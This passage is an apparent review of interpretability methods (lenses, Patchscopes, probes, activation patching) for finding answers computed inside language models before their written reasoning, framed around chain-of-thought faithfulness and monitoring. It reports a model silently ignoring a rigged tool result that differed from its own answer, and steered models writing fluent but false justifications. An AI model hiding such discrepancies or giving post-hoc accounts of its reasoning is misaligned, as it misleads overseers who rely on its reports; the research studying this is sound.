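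The J-lens replaces the later layers with one matrix. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a decoder that keeps some of those layers. They studied whether Huginn-3.5B solves problems step by step inside its loop, a set of four blocks that each vector passes through repeatedly before the model predicts a token. Two blocks come before the loop, and two more, called the coda, come after it. With 16 passes through the loop, a vector goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

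They read the output of each block with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs the vector through the two coda blocks before applying W_U. On arithmetic questions, the two gave very different top tokens for the same vector:

| Vector taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First block of the loop | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth block of the loop | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1" |

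The coda normally receives vectors only from the fourth block, which probably explains why it worked there and not after the first. The logit lens alone would have shown no numbers in the fourth block's vectors, even though the model was about to produce a number from them.

Lu and colleagues then tracked how the intermediate and final values ranked over the 16 passes. For 2 × 3 + 1, these values are 6 and 7. If the model worked in steps, the 6 should have risen before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer mostly ranked higher. They conclude that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the loop, but they do not rule out reasoning too subtle or distributed for their tools to detect.

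The ranks are weak evidence either way. The analysis covers 67 questions, because the model answered 19 per cent of the original 2,000 correctly and, of these, the researchers kept only those with single-digit values. For comparison, they tracked the token "the". Any digit is likely to outrank "the" on an arithmetic question, so the rise of the 6 could mean only that the model was predicting some digit. A wrong digit would have been a better control.

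A test of the model's performance is more convincing because it does not depend on any decoder. When the model had to answer school mathematics problems immediately, its accuracy never exceeded 5 per cent, even with 256 passes through the loop. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it reached 25 per cent under strict marking and 38 per cent under lenient marking. Any hidden reasoning in the loop therefore helped much less than written reasoning.

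### Language models as decoders

A decoder can also be a complete language model. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues give the model a second prompt and, as the model processes it, replace the vector for a placeholder word with the vector they want to read. The model then continues that prompt, which might ask for a description of the placeholder. Its output can be several words long, so the method isn't limited to single-token answers.

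A model used to decode a vector can compute an answer that the vector didn't contain. Suppose a researcher takes the vector at "Dallas", inserts it into a prompt that asks for the capital of the state, and gets "Austin". The vector may have contained only "Dallas", and the remaining layers may have computed "Austin" from it. The researcher can check this by repeating the test with a vector for "Dallas" from an unrelated sentence. If the output is still "Austin", the first result is no evidence that the original question had led the model to compute it.

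Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models specifically to read vectors. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original vector h and the reconstruction ĥ:

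loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that if another model can rebuild a vector from its description, the description must contain what is in the vector. To get readable descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each vector. After the full training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between vectors in three Claude models.

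That figure leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variation unexplained, and a hidden answer could easily be in this part. If an answer accounts for 1 per cent of the variation, leaving it out of the description barely reduces how much the pair explains. Important content can be a small part of a vector. When Gurnee and colleagues separated vectors for concepts into two parts, the part that let the model name the concept made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. A description that omits the answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer was absent.

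A description that mentions an answer may still be wrong, because the verbaliser often invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than its claims about specifics, which would include a particular number. They also found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They speculate that a verbaliser is less able to draw its own inferences than a model that can see the whole text, because it receives one vector and no other context. This is less reassuring for short sums, because a vector that represents 36, 59 and a plus sign gives the verbaliser all it needs to calculate 95 itself.

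The method did help find a precomputed answer in Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before it called the tool. A separate analysis traced the influence of trained features on the output and found features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem. This makes the case much stronger than it would be with the descriptions alone.

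Openly available verbalisers did poorly in a broader 2026 test that used about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions. The models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, had to answer immediately, and the verbalisers read the last token before the answer. Some descriptions were impressive. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's verbaliser gave the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But the descriptions did not reliably predict the models' answers and rarely contained coherent reasoning. Even the good examples may be invented, because descriptions based on guesses about the problem and the answer could plausibly have supported equally good reconstructions.

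The failures are also ambiguous. Gemma solved only 15 per cent of the problems, so there was often little correct reasoning to find. The verbaliser also read a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and Gemma may not have computed its answer by that point. Linear probes trained on a small amount of data predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better at that layer than always guessing "1", but they were right about 80 per cent of the time at the last layer.

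### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can find directions that no lens covers, but it can also easily give false positives.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, avoided probes in one experiment for this reason. They trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers between 1000 and 4999, with wrong answers for 5 per cent of the training problems. To find out whether the models still computed the correct sum after memorising a wrong one, they focused on its first digit. They explain in a footnote that a linear model can predict this digit quite well just by memorising pairs of leading digits.

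A linear probe can get the first digit of the sum right about 50 per cent of the time by reading only the two leading digits from the question and adding them itself. If those digits are 3 and 2, the sum starts with 5, or with 6 if the remaining digits carry a 1. A carry happens almost exactly half the time, and the probe can always ignore it. Such a probe could give each possible first digit k the score 2ks − k², where s is the sum of the two leading digits. For any fixed k this score is a linear function of s, and the highest score goes to k = s.

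Du and colleagues used the logit lens instead because it has no trained parts that could do this. On the problems with memorised wrong answers, the lens's top token at layer 2 was the correct first digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised one about 10 per cent of the time. At layer 3, these figures were about 0 and 100 per cent. The models had apparently begun the correct calculation and then overwritten its result. Ignoring the carry would also score 50 per cent, so the models may have added only the leading digits by layer 2.

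In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because these labels are unrelated to anything the model has learned, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their tests on grammatical properties, probes made from small neural networks often learned the random labels too, while linear probes were more selective.

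A control task detects when a probe has memorised answers, but not when the probe does the calculation itself. A probe that adds two numbers will do well on real sums and badly on random labels, so its selectivity will be high even if the model has not added anything. Detecting this requires a baseline probe trained on the question's digits alone, which the precedence study lacked. Testing on numbers absent from the probe's training data is also useful, but a probe that has learned to add will pass that test too.

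Even when a probe finds something the model computed, the model may not use it for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on sentence-comparison tasks in which a particular grammatical property, such as tense, could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered the property well above chance. Similarly, a probe at the end of a prompt might find the answer to a question even if the model never uses that copy and calculates the answer again in its written reasoning.

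## What can interventions show that reading cannot?

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Researchers replace the vector with the corresponding one from another run and observe what the model then writes.

### Copying from one sum to another

Suppose a model correctly answers "78 + 62 =" with 140 and "78 + 93 =" with 171, each as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues used this pair to illustrate their replacements of attention outputs. With whole vectors, the experiment goes as follows:

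1. Run the model on "78 + 93 =", the source, and save the last token's vector after every layer.
2. Run it on "78 + 62 =", the target, and at one layer replace the last token's vector with the saved one.
3. Let the layers above run as usual, and record the probabilities of 140 and 171.
4. Repeat for every layer.

At the lowest layers the answer should stay 140, because the last token has received nothing about 93 yet and the layers above can still get 62 from the target's tokens. At the top layer it must be 171, because the final vector determines the output. The layer at which the answer changes is informative because, from there on, the last token's vector is enough to determine the answer, whatever the other tokens contain.

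*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses only pairs of addition problems that the unmodified model answers correctly. It counts a patch as successful only if the model then outputs the exact answer to the source problem, so a patch that merely disrupts the model doesn't count.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure can change the conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the logits of the two answers. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a plot of probabilities can exaggerate one layer's effect and hide another's. But the logit difference can move towards 171 when a patch only damages the model and lowers the logit of 140, so Heimersheim and Nanda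 recommend checking each answer separately.

Interventions can also test whether a vector is sufficient or necessary for the right answer. Copying the vector from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Replacing the vector in a run that gives the right answer tests whether it is necessary. If a model keeps a result in two places and can use either, replacing one of them does not change the answer. So if a patch has no effect, this vector alone does not determine the answer, but the vector may still contain it.

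Researchers can also replace entries in the KV cache, which is especially relevant to reasoning prompts. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes runs that differed in one edit at the position just before a number. The model wrote the same first digit, 1, but then continued differently. Swapping the keys and values that the edit had changed, in layers 30 to 35 at that position, exactly reproduced the other continuation. Swapping only the values produced about 54 per cent of the change, and swapping only the keys about 14 per cent. So a vector at the end of the prompt can affect a later token without changing the next one. Because the edit was artificial, the experiment doesn't show that models normally store answers there.

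### Operands or answer?

The main difficulty in using patching to find hidden computation is that a copied vector may contain the question's numbers as well as, or instead of, the answer. In the restricted version of Llama-3-8B that Mamidanna and colleagues studied, the last token had all the information it needed after layer 16, about eight layers before the logit lens clearly showed the sum. A patch just above layer 16 could therefore produce 171 even if the copied vector contained only 78 and 93, which the upper layers would then add. With a reasoning prompt, the model could also do the addition in writing, hundreds of tokens later.

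Choosing a source in which both numbers differ helps to separate these possibilities. If the source is "41 + 93 =" and the target is still "78 + 62 =", the patched model's answer indicates what the vector supplied:

| Answer after the patch | What the copied vector supplied |
|---|---|
| 140 | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 171 (78 + 93) | The second number |
| 103 (41 + 62) | The first number |
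| 134 (41 + 93) | Both numbers, or their sum |

Feucht and colleagues used patching to follow each value separately in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The number to add reached the last token at layer 15, followed by the starting month, and the result was there by about layer 18. They could isolate the starting month only at its own token, because the number to add was already at the last token when the month arrived, so copying the whole vector there always moved both.

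An answer of 134 is still ambiguous, since the vector may have supplied the two numbers or their sum. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) addressed this in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* by using pairs of problems with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a component passes on the result, replacing its output should matter much less when the results are the same, whereas if it passes on the numbers, the replacement should matter either way.

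In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attention at the last token had its largest effect at layer 13, whether the results differed or were the same. The neurons after attention had their largest effect at layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, but at layers 14 to 18 when the results were the same. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that the neurons around layer 20 add information about the result.

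They also found that the neurons' effect became much smaller when the results were the same, but part of this comes from their measure. It averages two relative changes in probability, a rise for the source's answer and a fall for the target's. When the two answers are the same number, the measure reduces to

(P* − P)² / (2 · P · P*)

where P is the answer's probability before the patch and P* its probability afterwards. A 10 per cent rise then scores only 0.0045, whereas the same rise in the source's answer alone contributes 0.05 when the answers differ. The change in which layers matter most is therefore better evidence than the drop in size.

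Researchers can also match pairs on everything except one value. Brauer and colleagues transplanted filler tokens between questions with the same added number but different facts, so the transplanted tokens must have supplied either the new fact or something computed from it. The match doesn't show which, because the model could read the added number from the question and do the sum afterwards.

### One multiplication read four ways

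The methods can disagree widely, as they did in an informal forum exchange about how Qwen2.5-7B multiplies. One participant applied a natural language autoencoder to problems such as 7 × 24 = 168, which Qwen writes one digit at a time. The autoencoder's verbaliser, which covers only layer 20 of the model's 28, often described a different multiplication with the right digit in the right place, such as 2 × 8 = 16 for the 6 in 168. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied with patching experiments, and the first participant then trained linear probes.

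| Method | At layer 20 | In later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser | Digit in the description matches Qwen's output in 90.5% of cases | Not available |
| Linear probe | Predicts the digit in 50.8% of cases | Not reported |
| Patching | Copied answer has very low probability | Rises over layers 22 to 24, then levels off |
| Logit lens | Output digit has very low probability | Has barely begun to rise by layer 24 |

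When the descriptions and answers were shuffled, only 15 per cent matched, so the descriptions clearly contain information about the output. This leaves open whether Qwen had computed the digit by layer 20 or the verbaliser worked it out. The participant looked at 137 wrong digits that Qwen wrote on harder problems. The description matched the wrong digit in 88 cases and the correct digit in one, which suggests that it was following Qwen's calculation. But the verbaliser could have made the same mistakes, since it is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, according to its Hugging Face model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

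The probe has a similar problem. It predicted the digit with about as much confidence at layer 5 as at layer 20, although Batson was fairly sure that the model had not done the multiplication by layer 5. He suspected that attention had already brought over information that the probe could use to predict the digit. He prefers patching for estimating what a model has computed because patching requires information that the model itself can use.

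Batson copied three kinds of vector: one from a single problem with the desired answer, an average over all problems with that answer, and an average over problems with a given digit in a given place. Averaging reduces the operand problem. For example, 7 × 24, 8 × 21 and 12 × 14 all equal 168, so averaging their vectors preserves what they have in common and blurs the individual operands.

Averaging over problems with the same answer doesn't completely remove the operands. Apart from 1 × 161, the only way to write 161 as a product is 7 × 23, in either order, so its average may still contain those two numbers. With sums, the average operands still add up to the answer. For example, across all pairs of numbers from 0 to 95 that add up to 95, each number averages 47.5, so a layer that used only the size of the numbers could still get close to 95. Averaging over every problem with a 6 in the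 middle of its answer mixes far more operands. All three versions levelled off by layer 24, so the effect at that layer probably doesn't depend on copied operands.

At layer 24, the vector already determined the digit while the lens showed almost nothing, which is good evidence that a low lens reading can be a false negative. Patching at layer 20 had little effect, which may mean that Qwen had not computed the answer yet. But Qwen could also have computed part of the answer by then, and later layers could have replaced the copied part by reading the original numbers again.

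The participant also changed the verbaliser's text, for example from 6 to 7, and converted it back into a vector. This produced the intended digit in only about 5 per cent of cases. Since even vectors from real problems had little effect at layer 20, the failure doesn't show that the descriptions were wrong.

The exchange doesn't include detailed methods or success rates for the patching. Batson used the vectors at "=", "1" and "6", but only "=" is at the end of the prompt, and the other two are in the written answer. The answer comes right after "=", so the experiment shows that the lens can miss a usable answer, but not that Qwen prepares one before it reasons in writing.

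### The right answer by the wrong route

The model might never produce an averaged vector itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions create vectors that the model might never produce, including patches along the average difference between two groups of prompts. The patched model may then reach the expected answer through computation that it doesn't normally use.

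Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far an altered vector was from its natural neighbours did not help identify these false successes, and on a task about "he" and "she" it did worse than chance.

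Interventions trained to produce a chosen answer were especially vulnerable. On the same task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of these interventions' successes came mostly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes seemed to depend on such unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of trained intervention, which Liu and Chen had designed to avoid the direction the model normally uses. Their test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

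Copying a whole vector from a real run is less risky because the model produces such vectors itself, though not next to the target's other tokens. In the Qwen exchange, results for copies from single problems levelled off by the same layer as results for the averages, so the levelling off is less likely to be an artefact of averaging.

An unnatural vector can also break a model for reasons unrelated to what the experiment is testing. When Mamidanna and colleagues tested whether early layers need to exchange information between tokens, their context-dependent averages preserved the model's accuracy, but simpler methods, such as copying the input vectors straight past those layers, did not. A researcher who had tried only the simpler methods might have concluded that the early exchange was necessary.

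### When a patch misses what is there

A model may have copied information to other tokens before the researcher changes it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes edits to one field in a prompt, such as the status of an order. Without a chain of thought, updating only that field's keys and values had no effect on the model's decision, because later tokens in the prompt already contained a conclusion based on the old value. With a chain of thought, the cache also contained a conclusion from the prompt, but the model read the field again and the edit worked.

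*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports a related result for prompts in which a newer value replaces an older one. Recomputing the remaining text's cached states lowered accuracy on questions about the older value by 20 to 41 percentage points, while keeping the existing states and moving them closer together had little effect. The existing states had probably retained information about the older value.

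Later layers can also compensate for what a researcher removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they did this to layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70 per cent, so only about 30 per cent of the layer's contribution would be visible as a loss.

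*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads in several families of models. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit. The paper attributes perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation to normalisation, which divides the final vector by its size. Removing a contribution usually makes that vector smaller, so the division amplifies the rest.

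In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues later looked for the components responsible by studying how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary", but removing all three reduced its 2.57-logit lead over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They find backups by measuring how much more each head matters once the main heads are gone. They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

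Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They varied the strength of the signal from one or two important neurons in four models that judged statements true or false, and measured the contribution E of other components to the correct verdict:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. The term "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components counteract the important neurons even in the normal model, so weakening the signal also weakens their counteracting effect, which looks like repair. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation checked.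 The components tested were associated with words for truth and falsity, so the rule may not apply to arithmetic.

On either account, removing a hidden answer can have a much smaller effect than the answer normally has. If a researcher erases a suspected answer at the end of the prompt and the model still gets the question right, the model may well use that answer when it isn't erased.

A patch can also fail because it comes too early or too late. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports patches between two prompts, one of which has its names swapped so that the model no longer favours the correct description. Restoring the original vectors at the name tokens recovered 93 per cent of the lost preference at layer 12, 56 per cent at layer 16 and nothing at layer 24, because by then information from the names had already reached other tokens. Restoring the vectors at the marker tokens before layer 13 also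 failed, because these tokens receive information from the names in layers 13 to 16, so information from the swapped names then overwrote the restored vectors. Rana similarly explains that the early-layer patches had no effect because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions.

Replacing several positions at once avoids much of this. Restoring the names, markers and descriptions together in *Deneb-Vritra* recovered at least 86 per cent of the preference at every layer. But the more positions a researcher replaces, the more of the source's question they copy in. Replacing every position in the prompt would guarantee the source's answer, even if the model had not started to compute it.

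## What has been found inside models before their written reasoning begins?

People read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer and to catch mistakes or bad intentions. This is useful only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, so searching for the answer inside the model just before it starts writing matters beyond interpretability research. People may too readily conclude from a failed search that the written reasoning produces the answer, or from a successful one that the reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model writes it to support an answer it already has.

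Both conclusions can be wrong. A search can miss hidden work for any of the reasons in the earlier sections, and a model that has an answer early may still change it in response to what it writes.

### Single-word answers

Zahedi and colleagues measured how often an answer is readable inside a model before its written reasoning begins. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it to answer 400 questions step by step, 100 of each of four kinds, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They then looked for the answer in every layer at every token before the first token of reasoning, and counted it as readable if a lens ranked it first anywhere. As a control, they searched for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as Lisbon when the answer was Madrid.

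| Kind of question | Number kept | Answer readable with logit lens | Answer readable with J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
| Multi-hop (a fact about the country where a celebrity was born) | 44 | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
| Serial (deduction, or keeping track of a changing situation) | 73 | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

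One example question was about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, and the logit lens did so from layer 27. The model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning only later. The plain logit lens can therefore find an answer some time before the model writes it. It usually did so on retrieval questions, so finding nothing would be unusual for this model and this kind of question.

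However, the survey counted an answer found at any token in the prompt. In the Opera House example, the instruction to think step by step came after the question mark, so "Canberra" was readable several tokens before the prompt's end. The percentages don't measure how often a search of the last token alone would succeed.

The lenses appear to favour wrong answers in the ordering puzzles, probably because of how the answers were scored. When a question had several possible wrong answers, the researchers scored the one the lens ranked highest. Suppose a puzzle has five objects and the lens ranks each of them first 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the four wrong objects will then come first in about 19 per cent of puzzles (1 − 0.95⁴). The results are therefore about what we would expect if the lenses were equally likely to rank any object first.

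Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the order while it writes. That may be true, and because the same lenses worked on other questions, their failure here is more informative. But the survey would have missed a partly worked-out order, because no single token can express a relation such as "the hatchback is older than the convertible".

The researchers made no edits in this survey, and they say they haven't shown that the model uses the early answers. Gemma might retrieve "Canberra" while it processes the question and then retrieve it again after writing "Australia". They suggest swapping the answer inside the question and checking whether the reasoning changes or only the final answer does.

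### Yes-or-no answers

Linear probes find early answers especially well when there are only two possibilities. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models that were not specially trained to reason. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement followed from clues about order, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers ended the prompts with "Let's think step by step:" and read the vector at the colon.

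They grouped 500 training examples by the answer the model eventually gave and calculated the average vector for each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They scored each new example by the cosine between its vector and w. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points written reasoning added to the model's accuracy on logical deduction.

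| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sport | Logical deduction | Gain from reasoning on logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 | 10.2 |

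A probe can compute an answer that the model hasn't computed, but these probes did more than identify the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got only 77 per cent of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that perfectly detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of roughly 0.8 for predicting the model's answers. The actual AUC was 0.997, which means that the vector at the colon also distinguished the questions that the model would get wrong.

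Cox and colleagues think the probes are more likely to detect general concepts relevant to the task, such as implausibility, than a stored "my answer is A". They think these concepts determine the answer in context. When they applied the unembedding matrix to the probe directions, the top tokens tended to be words for such concepts ("impossible" for anachronisms) rather than answer labels. The models answered A or B, with the letters in random order. A researcher who searched for the letter with the logit lens could therefore find nothing, even if the concept that decides the answer was already present.

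The low scores on logical deduction are harder to interpret. Cox and colleagues attribute them to the written reasoning, because on average it improved accuracy most on this task. But the individual models don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Random sampling may also have lowered the scores. Cox and colleagues sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of words partly random, and no probe can predict the random part of an unsure model's answer.

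They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with "..." and had the model answer immediately. On logical deduction, the two smallest Qwen models gave the same answer as before every time. So these models didn't need the written steps for those answers, even though the probe at the colon predicted their answers poorly. The models may have held the information in another form or at other tokens, or they may have done the work only when they had to answer. The comparison is rough, because the AUC covers all responses and the removal test covers only correct ones. Still, it suggests that a weak reading at the end of the prompt doesn't prove that a model needs its written reasoning.

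A strong probe reading before the written reasoning begins doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a slightly altered version that pointed to the other answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed between 52 and 78 per cent of the answers, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. Calling the reasoning "post hoc" is therefore misleading, because it can still change an answer the model had before it wrote anything.

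Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different two-way choice in models trained to reason: whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They trained linear probes to predict this choice from vectors taken just before the first reasoning token in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks. At that point, the AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. It fell about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, but was close to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and at the end of the reasoning matched more than 80 per cent of the time, so the model may have changed its decision in up to a fifth of cases.

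Some of this success may come from the prompt itself, since the list of tools often makes it obvious whether any of them fits the request. One of the benchmarks combines a collection of requests that no tool fits with a collection of simple requests that one does, so a probe could do well just by telling the two collections apart. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone would show how much the model's internal vectors add.

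Results for one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, depend on the task. Cox and colleagues found that their probes were considerably weaker on it than on the other models, except on the anachronism task, and they suggest that reasoning models reach their answers largely in the written reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the same model's tool calls before it wrote any reasoning. The difference may therefore depend as much on the task as on the kind of model.

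### Steering the answer

Both groups then used their directions as steering vectors. Cox and colleagues added w to the model's vector at every token after the prompt. This changed the answer more often than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length did. The random directions also changed answers, generally levelling off at about half of them, which is the rate we would expect if the damage had left the model guessing. The advantage over random directions was greatest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions affected these models less.

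Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions. The next table shows their results at the strongest setting for the models with reasoning turned on, with 100 examples in each cell.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
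| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with an unrelated true-or-false direction never reversed a decision, so the effect was specific to the direction for tool calls.

In both studies, the steered models often wrote reasons for their new answers. One model supported a wrong answer about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" but only had a tool for setting the volume. Without steering, it wrote that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the user must have wanted the volume tool, then set the volume to 100. These cases show that a model can write a fluent explanation for a decision that the researchers imposed.

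These steering experiments are weaker evidence about what the model does on its own. Both groups kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, so the direction may have acted on the answer directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. To find out whether the state at the prompt's end matters, researchers would have to change only that state, without intervening on any later token. With reasoning turned off, the same vector at the same strength reversed only 18 to 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions. This suggests that the timing of the intervention is important, since much of the vector's effect may build up as the model writes.

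In GPT-OSS 20B, the probe predicted answers on anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. This may be because reasoning models depend more on their written text, as Cox and colleagues speculate, or because the steering method is too weak for them.

### When only Patchscopes finds the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to decide when a model had settled on its answer. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks. After each written step, they read the probability of the correct answer's token, treated the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing while the probability hardly changed.

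These readings are taken at the end of each step, but they have the same problems as readings at the end of the prompt. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the smallest value of an expression. After it wrote a sentence deriving that the expression was at least 16, the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00, even though the model had just written that number. After the next sentence, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", the probability was 1.00. Li and colleagues accept that in such cases the lens may capture the model's commitment to the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

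Because the lens tracks the correct answer, it can also miss a wrong answer that the model has already reached. If the correct answer were 16 and the model had already reached 12, the reading for 16 would be zero, even though the model might have done a good deal of hidden computation.

The researchers checked the lens against Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue. They used 8,864 steps from three models. The last figure in the table can be calculated from the other two in its column.

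| | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| The two methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative because it rarely detects an answer that Patchscopes doesn't also find. On this view, the lens missed answers in about a quarter of the steps. But Patchscopes may have computed some of those answers itself, in which case the lens didn't miss them.

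The figures are consistent with both explanations. They are also weaker evidence about the lens than they seem, because the steps on which the methods agree include those where neither finds the answer. If the lens had never found an answer in the middle layers, and Patchscopes had found one in 24.4 per cent of steps, the methods would agree on 75.6 per cent of steps and there would be no cases where only the lens succeeded. These are exactly the reported results. The lens may well have found very little in those layers, though the results don't prove that it found nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the nine models, more than 80 per cent of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13 per cent of the layers.

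At the final layer, the logit lens can miss answers because the next token after a reasoning step is usually something else. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 per cent of steps, but this is little reassurance because the tuned lens can miss answers for the same reason.

An intervention by Li and colleagues gives some support to the positive readings. They removed the part of a vector that lies along the answer token's row of W_U and let the model continue. In the most affected combination of model, benchmark and layer, this changed whether the final answer was correct for 11 of 20 problems. However, they tried strengths of up to ten times what is needed to remove that part, and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At high strengths, some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer, so some of the 11 changes may be due to general damage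 rather than to removing the answer. The test also does not cover answers stored in other directions.

### Multiple-choice questions, easy and hard

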